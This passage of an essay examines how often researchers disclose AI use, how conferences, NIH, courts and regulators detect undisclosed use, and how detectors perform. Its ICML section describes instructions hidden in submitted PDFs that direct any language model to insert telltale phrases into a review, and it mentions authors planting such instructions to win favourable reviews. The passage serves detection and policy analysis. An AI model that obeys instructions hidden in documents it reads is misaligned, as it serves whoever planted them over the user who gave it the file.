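The figure of one in a thousand probably understates how often authors comply. He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals, like Elsevier's, ask for a separate section before the references. A search limited to the methods and acknowledgements would have missed these statements, and no search of published papers can find disclosures made in a cover letter or on a submission form. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may predate the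 rule they appear to break.

The BMJ Group has required every submitting author to answer a question about AI since April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found that 5.7% of 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in 2024 disclosed any use. Their conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, breaks down the 1,431 manuscripts that did. Of these, 87% reported using AI to improve the writing, and only 44 reported using it to collect or analyse data. Only 15 reported using it to write code, which is very few given that chatbots were already writing a good deal of code in 2024.

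At 13 JAMA Network journals, authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) between September 2023 and May 2025. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that the rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that time. Half of those who declared AI use said they used it for language and editing, and about 12% for data analysis or statistics. Perlis, who edits one of the network's journals, told MedPage Today (2026) that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that journals "simply have to trust authors to be honest".

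Authors declared AI use more often in letters to the editor and opinion pieces than in research articles. Since August 2026, JAMA journals have prohibited AI-generated letters, so an author who discloses generating one with AI admits to breaking the rules. Authors will probably declare AI use in letters less often, whether or not they actually use it less.

Neither publisher had an independent measure of how many authors used AI. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) measured this by running a commercial detector over submissions to its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024. It had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false alarms were rare. In the first half of 2025 it flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts, but authors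 disclosed AI use in only 9% of submissions, although the AACR requires disclosure.

Nine is a quarter of thirty-six, so at most a quarter of the flagged authors disclosed their use of AI. The share is lower if some authors who disclosed were not flagged. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, relays a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed. The detector could not distinguish AI translation or editing from text AI had written from scratch, so the undisclosed uses may include many that a reader would not care about.

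Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used a different detector on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. It classified 195 as more than a tenth AI-written, and the monthly share reached 11.3% by the end of that period. Six of the 195 disclosed AI help with the writing. Another 9 articles disclosed such help but were not flagged, either because the detector missed it or because AI had contributed less than a tenth of the text.

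### Why the rates differ so much

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found a statement about AI use in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Papers | Period | Where authors disclosed | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published papers, many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
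| 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022 to March 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| 82,829 submissions to JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | Questions at submission | 2.7% |
| 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | Questions at submission | 5.7% |
| 7,177 submissions to AACR journals | January to June 2025 | Declaration at submission | 9% |
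| 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | Paper or submission checklist | 40% |
| 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR | 2025 | Section of the paper | 64% |

Reported disclosure rates depend heavily on where researchers looked. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*, about twenty times the rate Wolfrath and colleagues found in the journal's published articles. Part of this gap is an artefact, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with the text, searched for the names of well-known models, and included articles published before the journal had a rule. But even if all fifteen disclosures they found came from half of the articles, the rate would be only about 0.4%. It seems that many authors disclose their AI use to the journal but the disclosure never reaches readers.

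Estimates of how many authors had something to disclose vary just as much. In the same 2024 AACR submissions, the detector flagged 23% of abstracts but 10% of methods sections. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University, estimates that 12.4% of biomedical papers published in 2025 contain at least one AI-written passage. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 89% for December 2025, but they count any sign of AI in the vocabulary, including light editing. For the same number of disclosures, the compliance rate would be about seven times lower using the 89% estimate than using the 12.4% one.

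Surveys add a further problem because they measure AI use by researcher rather than by paper. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which between 28% and 76% of researchers said they used AI. A researcher who once asked a chatbot to summarise an article counts as a user in such a survey, but may have nothing to disclose about a later manuscript.

These differences cannot explain the gap between medicine and computer science. Most disclosures in both fields are for help with writing or editing, so the rates for that use can be compared directly. Editing appears in 96.5% of the ICLR statements, or about 62% of all ICLR submissions, while about 5% of BMJ submissions disclosed help with writing.

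Computer scientists do use AI more, though probably not twelve times as much. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers and the *Nature* journals. The ICLR submissions also came about a year after the BMJ study. Disclosure was rising in that period, but the JAMA Network's rate rose by less than three percentage points in twenty months. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of the journal *Ophthalmology Science*, found that only 28 of the journal's 633 research articles (4.4%) from January 2024 to May 2026 disclosed AI writing help.

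The wording of the rules explains less about how often authors disclose AI use than one might expect. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI, which probably helped, but the BMJ Group required authors to answer a question about AI use and got far fewer disclosures. Conference organisers can desk-reject papers that break their rules, though Mohapatra and Pruthi describe enforcement of the disclosure policies as lax.

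Custom may matter more. ICLR submissions are public, so authors can see that their colleagues disclose and copy the wording. De Bie's count suggests such a custom can form quickly. He read all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics during one week of September 2026. Sixty-seven of them (44%) had an AI statement, and 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself. The sample is small, but these authors volunteered the kind of use that medical authors almost never report.

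None of the percentages in the table is a compliance rate. The 40% at EMNLP would be perfect compliance if the other 60% of authors had used no AI, but that seems unlikely among researchers who study language models. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) gives a more direct indication, reporting that nearly half of journal authors in the Oxford University Press survey did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use.

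### What the statements leave out

A high disclosure rate is of little use if the statements lack detail. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, and that most of the 35 had adopted theirs from one of four professional societies. None of the four specifies which details a statement must contain, and 91% of the EMNLP statements are only one or two sentences long.

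Of the 109 computer scientists in their survey, 71% expected a statement to include an acceptance of responsibility, which most lack, and 62% wanted to know how people had overseen the AI's work. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model, although a reader trying to trace a faulty model would need it. They considered a list of things the AI had not done least necessary, but nearly half of the ICLR statements include one.

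The same AI-use disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. It describes the model's role in editing, accepts responsibility, and says the model had no part in the ideas or experiments. A detector classified the text as AI-generated. The disclosure was not written to describe any particular paper, but a conference that checked only whether one was present would pass all 95 submissions.

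Survey respondents rated the need to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing new hypotheses 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, cleaning a dataset 3.24, writing code 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Springer Nature puts data cleaning in the same low-risk group as polishing language, which is hard to reconcile with the survey score and with the risk that a program will silently drop the wrong rows and reverse a result.

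How closely a person supervised the AI affected ratings almost as much as the task did. Ratings rose by about half a point when respondents imagined loose supervision and fell by nearly as much when they imagined close supervision. The total difference of 0.93 points is close to the gap between the ratings for proposing a hypothesis and for finding literature. Opinions varied widely, however, and the respondents were volunteers who probably cared about disclosure more than most of their colleagues do.

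### Whether to exempt help with writing

Some editors think journals should stop asking authors whether they used AI for writing. Harlan Krumholz, editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, announced in 2026 that his journal does not require authors to disclose AI used only for writing. AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section. Cademartiri (2026) supports the policy in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, arguing that nobody can draw a reproducible line between minor editing and substantial rewriting. He adds that a disclosure rule would make other authors declare help with English that native speakers don't need.

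Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, makes a fuller case against disclosure, with some discomfort, since he requires it from his own students. A detector cannot reconstruct from the text how an author worked, so it could miss an argument taken from a chatbot if the author wrote every sentence unaided. Disclosure rules therefore burden only honest authors. A disclosure may also prejudice reviewers before they start reading, and they have to check the evidence and references with or without one. Turner expects today's disclosures to eventually look as odd as a 1990s spellcheck disclosure would look now.

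The argument against requiring authors to disclose AI editing gets stronger as AI use spreads. If nine papers in ten show signs of AI editing, readers would assume it without being told. Routine disclosures can even do harm, because reviewers who see dozens of them learn to skip the section and can miss the one in which an author mentions that AI generated the control data.

Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from AI disclosure because the term has no clear boundary. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, he compares silence about AI use to silence about a conflict of interest and calls it "a lie". He is right that a vague exemption invites abuse. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports that 75 of 110 researchers who used AI had not disclosed it, and that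 45 of those 75 thought their use too minor to mention. But requiring researchers to disclose all AI use would mostly produce more statements about using it to fix grammar.

A better reply is to keep the requirement but tie it to particular research tasks. Mohapatra and Pruthi use the survey scores to set three tiers. Disclosure is mandatory for tasks that score 3.5 or higher, recommended from 2.5 and optional below that. Disclosing edits for readability would be optional, which gives Krumholz most of what he wants. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, similarly proposes matching the disclosure to the risk. Even advocates of disclosure often make an exception for prose editing. De Bie recommends reporting language editing but thinks it is not always necessary. He also warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous in mathematics, where it can mean checking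 the proof.

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for mandatory detailed disclosure in mathematics, and Kretschmer's own statement shows how little effort this takes. In two sentences, he names the model, lists the four tasks he gave it, including looking for legal precedents and reminding him of words he could not recall, and says that he did all the writing. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026) says authors should report AI tools in the methods section like any other instrument. Krumholz takes the same position for research uses.

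The proposed tiers are too lenient for safety-critical work. Only three of the 21 tasks are in the mandatory tier: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. In the air tank example, the agent's assumption of 1,000 pressure cycles would probably count as suggesting experimental parameters, for which disclosure is recommended but not required. Mohapatra and Pruthi encourage other venues to repeat the survey and set their own tiers. An engineering journal could survey people who review pressure vessels, who might well place that task in the mandatory tier.

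A list of tasks also doesn't show how an author used the AI's output. Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation from cognitive delegation, in which the output becomes a basis for the author's own judgement. Having AI collect possible references is routine if the author then reads and assesses each one. If the author lets the AI's selection decide which studies to include, readers need to know, but a task list would describe both uses the same way. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, similarly objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped.

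Krumholz's line between writing and research works well for a clinical trial, where the data exist before anyone drafts the paper, but badly for a document whose content is decided during drafting. Someone writing a toxicology summary, for example, chooses which findings to include as they go. A person who gave that choice to an AI system could honestly call it help with writing, so a rule for such documents should explicitly require disclosure of who chose the findings.

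## Finding and punishing undisclosed AI use at conferences, in grant funding and in court

A disclosure rule has little force if nobody can tell when an author breaks it. A conference or court usually sees only the finished document, but three kinds of evidence can help it detect undisclosed AI use. Statistical detectors estimate from the wording whether a language model produced a text. Organisers can hide an instruction in a file before sending it out, so that a model asked to read the file will put a telltale phrase in its answer. Finally, a document may contain mistakes that people seldom make unaided, such as references to works that do not exist.

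A detector's score is evidence about wording, and can't show who supplied the argument or did the analysis. A phrase hidden in a manuscript that turns up in a peer review is much stronger evidence, because it shows that somebody gave the file to a model and used the answer. An invented reference shows that nobody looked the work up, which is a serious failing whether a person or a model wrote it. For that reason, courts sometimes don't decide whether AI was used. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's summary of US court orders, reports that a federal appeals court admonished a lawyer for citing three nonexistent cases but did not decide whether AI had produced them.

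### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose a conference runs 10,000 papers through a detector that flags 90% of papers with concealed AI writing (its sensitivity) and 1% of all other papers (its false positive rate). If 20% of the papers contain concealed AI writing, the detector flags 1,800 of those 2,000 papers and 80 of the other 8,000, so about 96% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, it flags 90 of those 100 papers and 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged authors have done nothing wrong.

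The detector is equally good in both cases, but the base rate, the share of authors who conceal AI use, differs. If the base rate is *p*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A conference can measure *s* and *f* in advance but has to guess *p*, and estimates of how many papers involve AI vary so widely that the guess will be rough.

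Vendors advertise far better figures than those in the example. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records a claim by Pangram, a detection company, of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text with almost no false positives. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found good support for the claim about false positives but much less for the claim about accuracy. They had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts that predate ChatGPT, then tested Pangram on 400 rewrites from each version and 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the study.

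If 100 of 10,000 authors concealed their AI use, a detector with that false positive rate would flag about two innocent people. If all 100 had used Muse-Glimmer, the detector would catch about 20 of them. Its flags would be fairly trustworthy, but it would miss about 80 concealers. Detectors may do better on whole papers, since they are less reliable on short texts such as abstracts.

New models cause much of the difficulty in detecting AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, and one trained only on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, its successor in the study. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged about one human abstract in eight. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of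 the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without a list of the models the detector was tested on. In September 2026, Pangram retired the version of its detector that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested.

General-purpose models may be better detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that three leading models, including Opus 5.5, identify AI prose with 94–95% accuracy and almost no false positives.

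Documents that mix human and AI writing are harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT and found few false positives when it counted only "AI" labels. Also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised the false positive rate of one detector, GPTZero, about tenfold. Leading detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave conflicting answers for 118 of 1,000 articles, and only Pangram flagged AI use in 108 of them.

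AI detectors have also wrongly flagged some groups of writers more often than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven popular detectors classified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors apparently treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often choose common words.

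More recent evidence suggests that the bias depends on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Paid human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. Park and colleagues did not test commercial products. Turnitin, which sells one, has said that the difference between native and non-native writers appears only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The pattern may also differ in other languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native essays in Czech were, on average, less predictable than native ones. A conference can check its detector for this bias by running it on papers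 that its non-native authors published before 2022.

### Detectors at NeurIPS and ICLR

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, decided some cases in 2026 by a detector's score. Its position paper track, for papers that argue for a view, allowed AI in the research but limited its use in the writing to copy-editing and similar changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS ran the detector, Pangram, on 969 submissions and rejected 178 of them (18.4%), normally with no appeal. For another 123, it gave authors the chance to prove that they had complied.

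A paper's score was the share of its passages that Pangram classified as AI-generated. The chairs rejected 77 papers with scores of at least 90% on the score alone, and 79 with scores of at least 80% whose authors had other suspicious submissions. The other 22 rejected papers scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or failed to declare it. A paper with the same score would not have been rejected if its authors had admitted using AI. These 22 rejections are the clearest example of a penalty for false or missing disclosure at any of these conferences.

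The chairs had first tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. In a trial on ten text samples, it never flagged proofreading or copy-editing. These samples are small. Finding no false flags in 159 papers is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 2%, which could mean as many as 18 innocent authors among 969. But other audits had put Pangram's rate below 0.1%, and most of the rejected papers scored well above 50%. Authors who appealed had to supply the paper's version history, including a draft from before they used AI, which amounts to a basic provenance record.

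ICLR's rule was broader, but the conference used detectors more cautiously. ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, including for ideas, code and analysis, and held them responsible for whatever the model produced. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. It would use detectors only to pick out papers for a closer look, and would act if an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, found concrete evidence such as a false claim or an invented reference.

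ICLR treated reviews similarly, running two detectors on more than 75,000 of them and telling area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then considered the flag one sign of a poor review, much as they would if the review were suspiciously short.

To find invented references, the organisers used a program that compared each paper's bibliography with several databases and a web search. The program made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references and the programme chairs checked them again, so at least three people looked at each paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed appeals. In all, it desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural and content violations of every kind.

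An invented reference is fair grounds for an accusation, because anyone can check it and a wrongly accused author can produce the cited work. But it is a poor test of honesty. One invented reference would get a paper rejected even if its author had fully disclosed AI use, while someone who concealed an AI-generated analysis would pass after spending an hour checking the bibliography.

### Hidden instructions at ICML

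The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) pursued reviewers, rather than authors, who broke their promises about AI use. Surveys of past reviewers had shown that about 40% strongly preferred a ban on AI in reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use it. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two policies ICML adopted in response. Policy A banned AI altogether, while Policy B let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. ICML asked reviewers which policy they preferred and assigned Policy A only to those who chose it or said they would accept either.

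The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review would probably submit both phrases.

Choosing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, explain that a search for typical AI phrases would repeatedly and wrongly accuse people who happen to write that way. An honest reviewer can match randomly chosen phrases only by coincidence, whatever their style or first language. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. ICML calculated a probability of 0.0001 that it had wrongly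 flagged even one review under Policy A. By comparison, a detector that wrongly flags one text in 5,000 would flag about 16 human-written reviews out of 80,000, roughly the total ICML received.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the marks identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. A person read each flagged review to make sure its writer had not merely mentioned the hidden instruction. ICML deleted them and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. For each submission, the conference requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were nominated this way. ICML rejected the 497 papers they were nominated for, about 2% of all submissions.

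The true number of violations was probably higher. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests. The trick was also public for most of the review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could easily avoid being caught. The organisers thought they might have caught only the most careless offenders.

NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust reviewing depends on. Auer found the instructions after converting a PDF to a Word file. He at first rejected the paper because he reasonably suspected its authors had planted them, as some authors do to get a favourable review. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, replied that researchers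 had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

Shah has the better argument where reviewers chose the ban themselves, because the marks don't harm anyone who keeps the promise, except in mix-ups like Auer's. The penalty is harder to defend because many papers have several authors, and people who had reviewed nothing lost their papers over a coauthor's review.

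The method is also of little use for checking authors. ICML could mark the PDFs because it sent them to the reviewers, but no conference controls the files that authors work from. A drug regulator could use hidden instructions to find out whether its assessors paste submissions into a chatbot, but not whether the company used one to write them.

### The NIH notice on grant applications

Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI* reports that AI tools had helped some investigators submit more than 40 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in a single round. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in University of Rhode Island's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, NIH said it would not consider an application to be the applicant's original ideas if the whole or any section was "substantially developed by AI". The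 notice, which took effect on 25 September 2025, permits AI help with limited aspects of an application and caps each investigator at six applications a year.

NIH uses software to detect AI content, and the possible penalties are much more severe than having a conference paper rejected. The University of Rochester told its researchers that if the agency detects AI content after making an award, it may refer the case for a finding of research misconduct. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, NIH can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant.

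UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that no section of the application was "substantially" developed by AI, but it is unclear what that word covers. Granted AI's *NIH AI Grant Policy NOT-OD-25-132* (2026), a post by a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that eight months after the notice took effect, few research offices could say with certainty what counted as substantial. A scientist who had a model rewrite three pages of notes could in good faith either sign the certification or refuse to.

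There is no well-known case of NIH imposing these penalties under the notice. NIH would have difficulty basing a misconduct finding on a detector's score, because the score is based on an application's wording and the notice concerns whose ideas it contains. The cap on applications is much easier to enforce, since NIH only has to count them.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have punished careless AI use more often than any conference or funder. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes fabricate those decisions or quotations from them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a fabricated case was real and received the reply that it was.

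Penalties have grown since then. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), a judge charged $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The total, including the other side's legal fees, came to $110,204. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi barred two lawyers from appearing in the district for two years.

Lying about the mistake tends to make the penalty worse. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a lawyer told the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, three times that AI had played no part in a brief, then said it might have. The court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and attributed the discipline to their "repeated failure of candor". In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Lawyers who admit the mistake can still be penalized.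 In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the judge gave a lawyer credit for honesty but still fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case.

Some courts have also tried certification orders, which require lawyers to sign a statement about AI or about their citations. The Ninth Circuit ordered the firm in *Lnu* to certify its AI use and citation checks for two years. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all lawyers and decided existing rules were enough. Lawyers who sign a federal court filing already certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, as do applicants who sign a filing at the patent office.

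Newer proposals set rules for citations, whatever tool the lawyer used. *Commit or Abstain* (2026) describes one from the State Bar of California that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and a similar one in Texas. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that already requires such verification. Under this approach, lawyers do not have to decide whether a legal database with built-in AI counts as "using AI". It also covers the errors such databases make. In one test, commercial legal research tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of queries.

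### Whether sanctions reduced the problem

The number of cases has risen steeply despite the sanctions. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, listed 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. *Commit or Abstain* gives a slightly higher total of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

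Other countries show the same trend on a smaller scale. Law360 Canada (2026) counted 7 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024 and 80 in 2025. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026.

Several judges have concluded that mild penalties do not work. In 2025 an Alabama court disqualified three lawyers from a case, writing that reprimands and modest fines had failed to deter lawyers. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit called smaller fines "plainly" inadequate and fined two lawyers $15,000 each. Even a personal penalty doesn't always prevent a repeat. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, the judge fined the lead lawyer and his firm $3,000 in 2025 and another $5,000 in 2026, after a later brief attributed a decision to the wrong court. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, has observed that the problem persists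 despite judges' standing orders on AI.

These counts can't show that sanctions had no effect, though. They include only decisions in which a judge noticed a problem, and judges now look for it. Opposing lawyers also have more reason to look, because judges in at least two cases reported by the ABA Journal refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had failed to point out an opponent's fake citations. Far more people use AI to write court papers than in 2023. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold and bad citations fivefold, the case count would rise sharply even though the number of bad citations per filing had halved. To measure deterrence, someone would have to sample filings at random, check every citation, and compare courts that adopted certification orders with similar courts that did not.

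Threats against lawyers also don't reach most of the people involved. About 885 of the US entries concern people representing themselves, compared with 587 that involve a lawyer. *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) points out that self-represented litigants often lack access to legal databases and don't know that AI can invent a case. They have no licence to lose, and a free citation checker on the court's website would probably help them more than a larger fine.

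### AI analysis leaves fewer traces

None of these methods would have caught the engineer with the compressed-air tank. Suppose the engineer had written the report unaided and cited only real standards, but had not mentioned that an AI agent assumed the figure of 1,000 pressure cycles. A detector would find human prose, and a reference checker would find a sound bibliography. The report would still mislead readers about who chose the figure, which neither tool can tell from the figure itself.

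The people caught in these cases had mostly pasted text without reading it, cited works they had never looked up, or broken a promise about AI writing. Heavier penalties for such lapses may lead authors to check their references, which is worthwhile, but undisclosed AI analysis would then be even harder to notice. ICLR's disclosure rule covered AI analysis, but the conference mainly checked papers for invented references.

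Detectors may eventually also help investigators determine whether the ideas in a text came from a person or an AI system. The models in *Frontier models need only one text* could tell the difference with 89–90% accuracy. Such a result could give an investigator reason to ask questions, but it would not show what an agent had tried and left out. Only someone with access to the project's files could establish that.

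## Submissions to medicine and aviation regulators: signed statements backed by inspection

Some regulators have access to a project's files. FDA investigators can enter a drug factory, read its records and question its staff. A company that refuses them entry can no longer lawfully sell drugs made there in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relies partly on manufacturers' own engineers to check designs on its behalf. Neither agency could repeat all the work it judges, so both start from statements that applicants write and sign.

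### What the FDA wants to know about an AI model

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies whose AI models produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its recommendations are not binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

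The guidance has seven steps. The company first defines the question the model will help to answer, then the context of use, which is the model's specific role and whether other evidence will bear on the same question. Next, it assesses the model risk and writes a plan for establishing that the model is credible enough for that use. It then carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate.

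Model risk depends on influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The FDA gives no formula for combining them. A company rates each separately and finds the risk on a grid, where a rise in either one raises the risk.

One of the agency's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict from laboratory values and other baseline data which participants can safely go home. The model risk is high because the model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high. The model alone would decide, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

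The FDA's example ends there, but some invented numbers show the purpose of the later steps. Suppose the company tests the model on 400 participants from a separate trial, 20 of whom had the reaction. The model rates 300 people as low risk, including 2 of those 20, so it is right about 316 of the 400, or 79%. A model that rated everyone as low risk would be right about 95% of them, but it would send home all 20 people who had the reaction.

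The model identified 18 of the 20 endangered people, or 90%, which is a more informative figure. With only 20 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the model might miss nearly a third of the people who need a hospital bed. An application that reported only the 90% would be accurate but misleading, and the FDA recommends giving a confidence interval with every performance estimate.

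The company could respond by collecting more data, or by having a doctor examine everyone the model rates as low risk before they leave. Adding a second source of evidence reduces the model's influence. In the agency's other example, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. That model is only medium risk because the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch.

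The plan should describe the model's design, the data used to develop it, how the company kept the test data separate, and the model's known limitations. The FDA may ask for very little of this if the model is low-risk, and for all of it or more if the risk is high. It doesn't always expect to receive the final report. It urges companies to discuss the plan early and to settle whether the report will go into a submission or stay in the company's files until an inspector asks for it. Companies that use AI to monitor side effects after a drug is on sale generally keep such documents themselves.

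This framework suits a model that a company has trained for one purpose, but it fits a commercial language model badly. The FDA wants companies to specify the dataset used to train any pre-trained model, but a company using someone else's chatbot usually cannot find out what that dataset was. The framework also has no obvious place for the small choices an agent makes along the way. If an agent drops three patients from an analysis or assumes 1,000 pressure cycles, that choice may not appear in the report unless the company included such choices in the context of use.

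### Neither the American nor the European text is final

The guidance was still a draft awaiting finalization in mid-2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. Several of the people behind the agency's AI plans have left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported the departures of the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, though the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. In July the drug centre added guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year, but *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) notes that the centre is free to depart from that list. An executive order has federal agencies replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so finding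 the final version may require a different search term.

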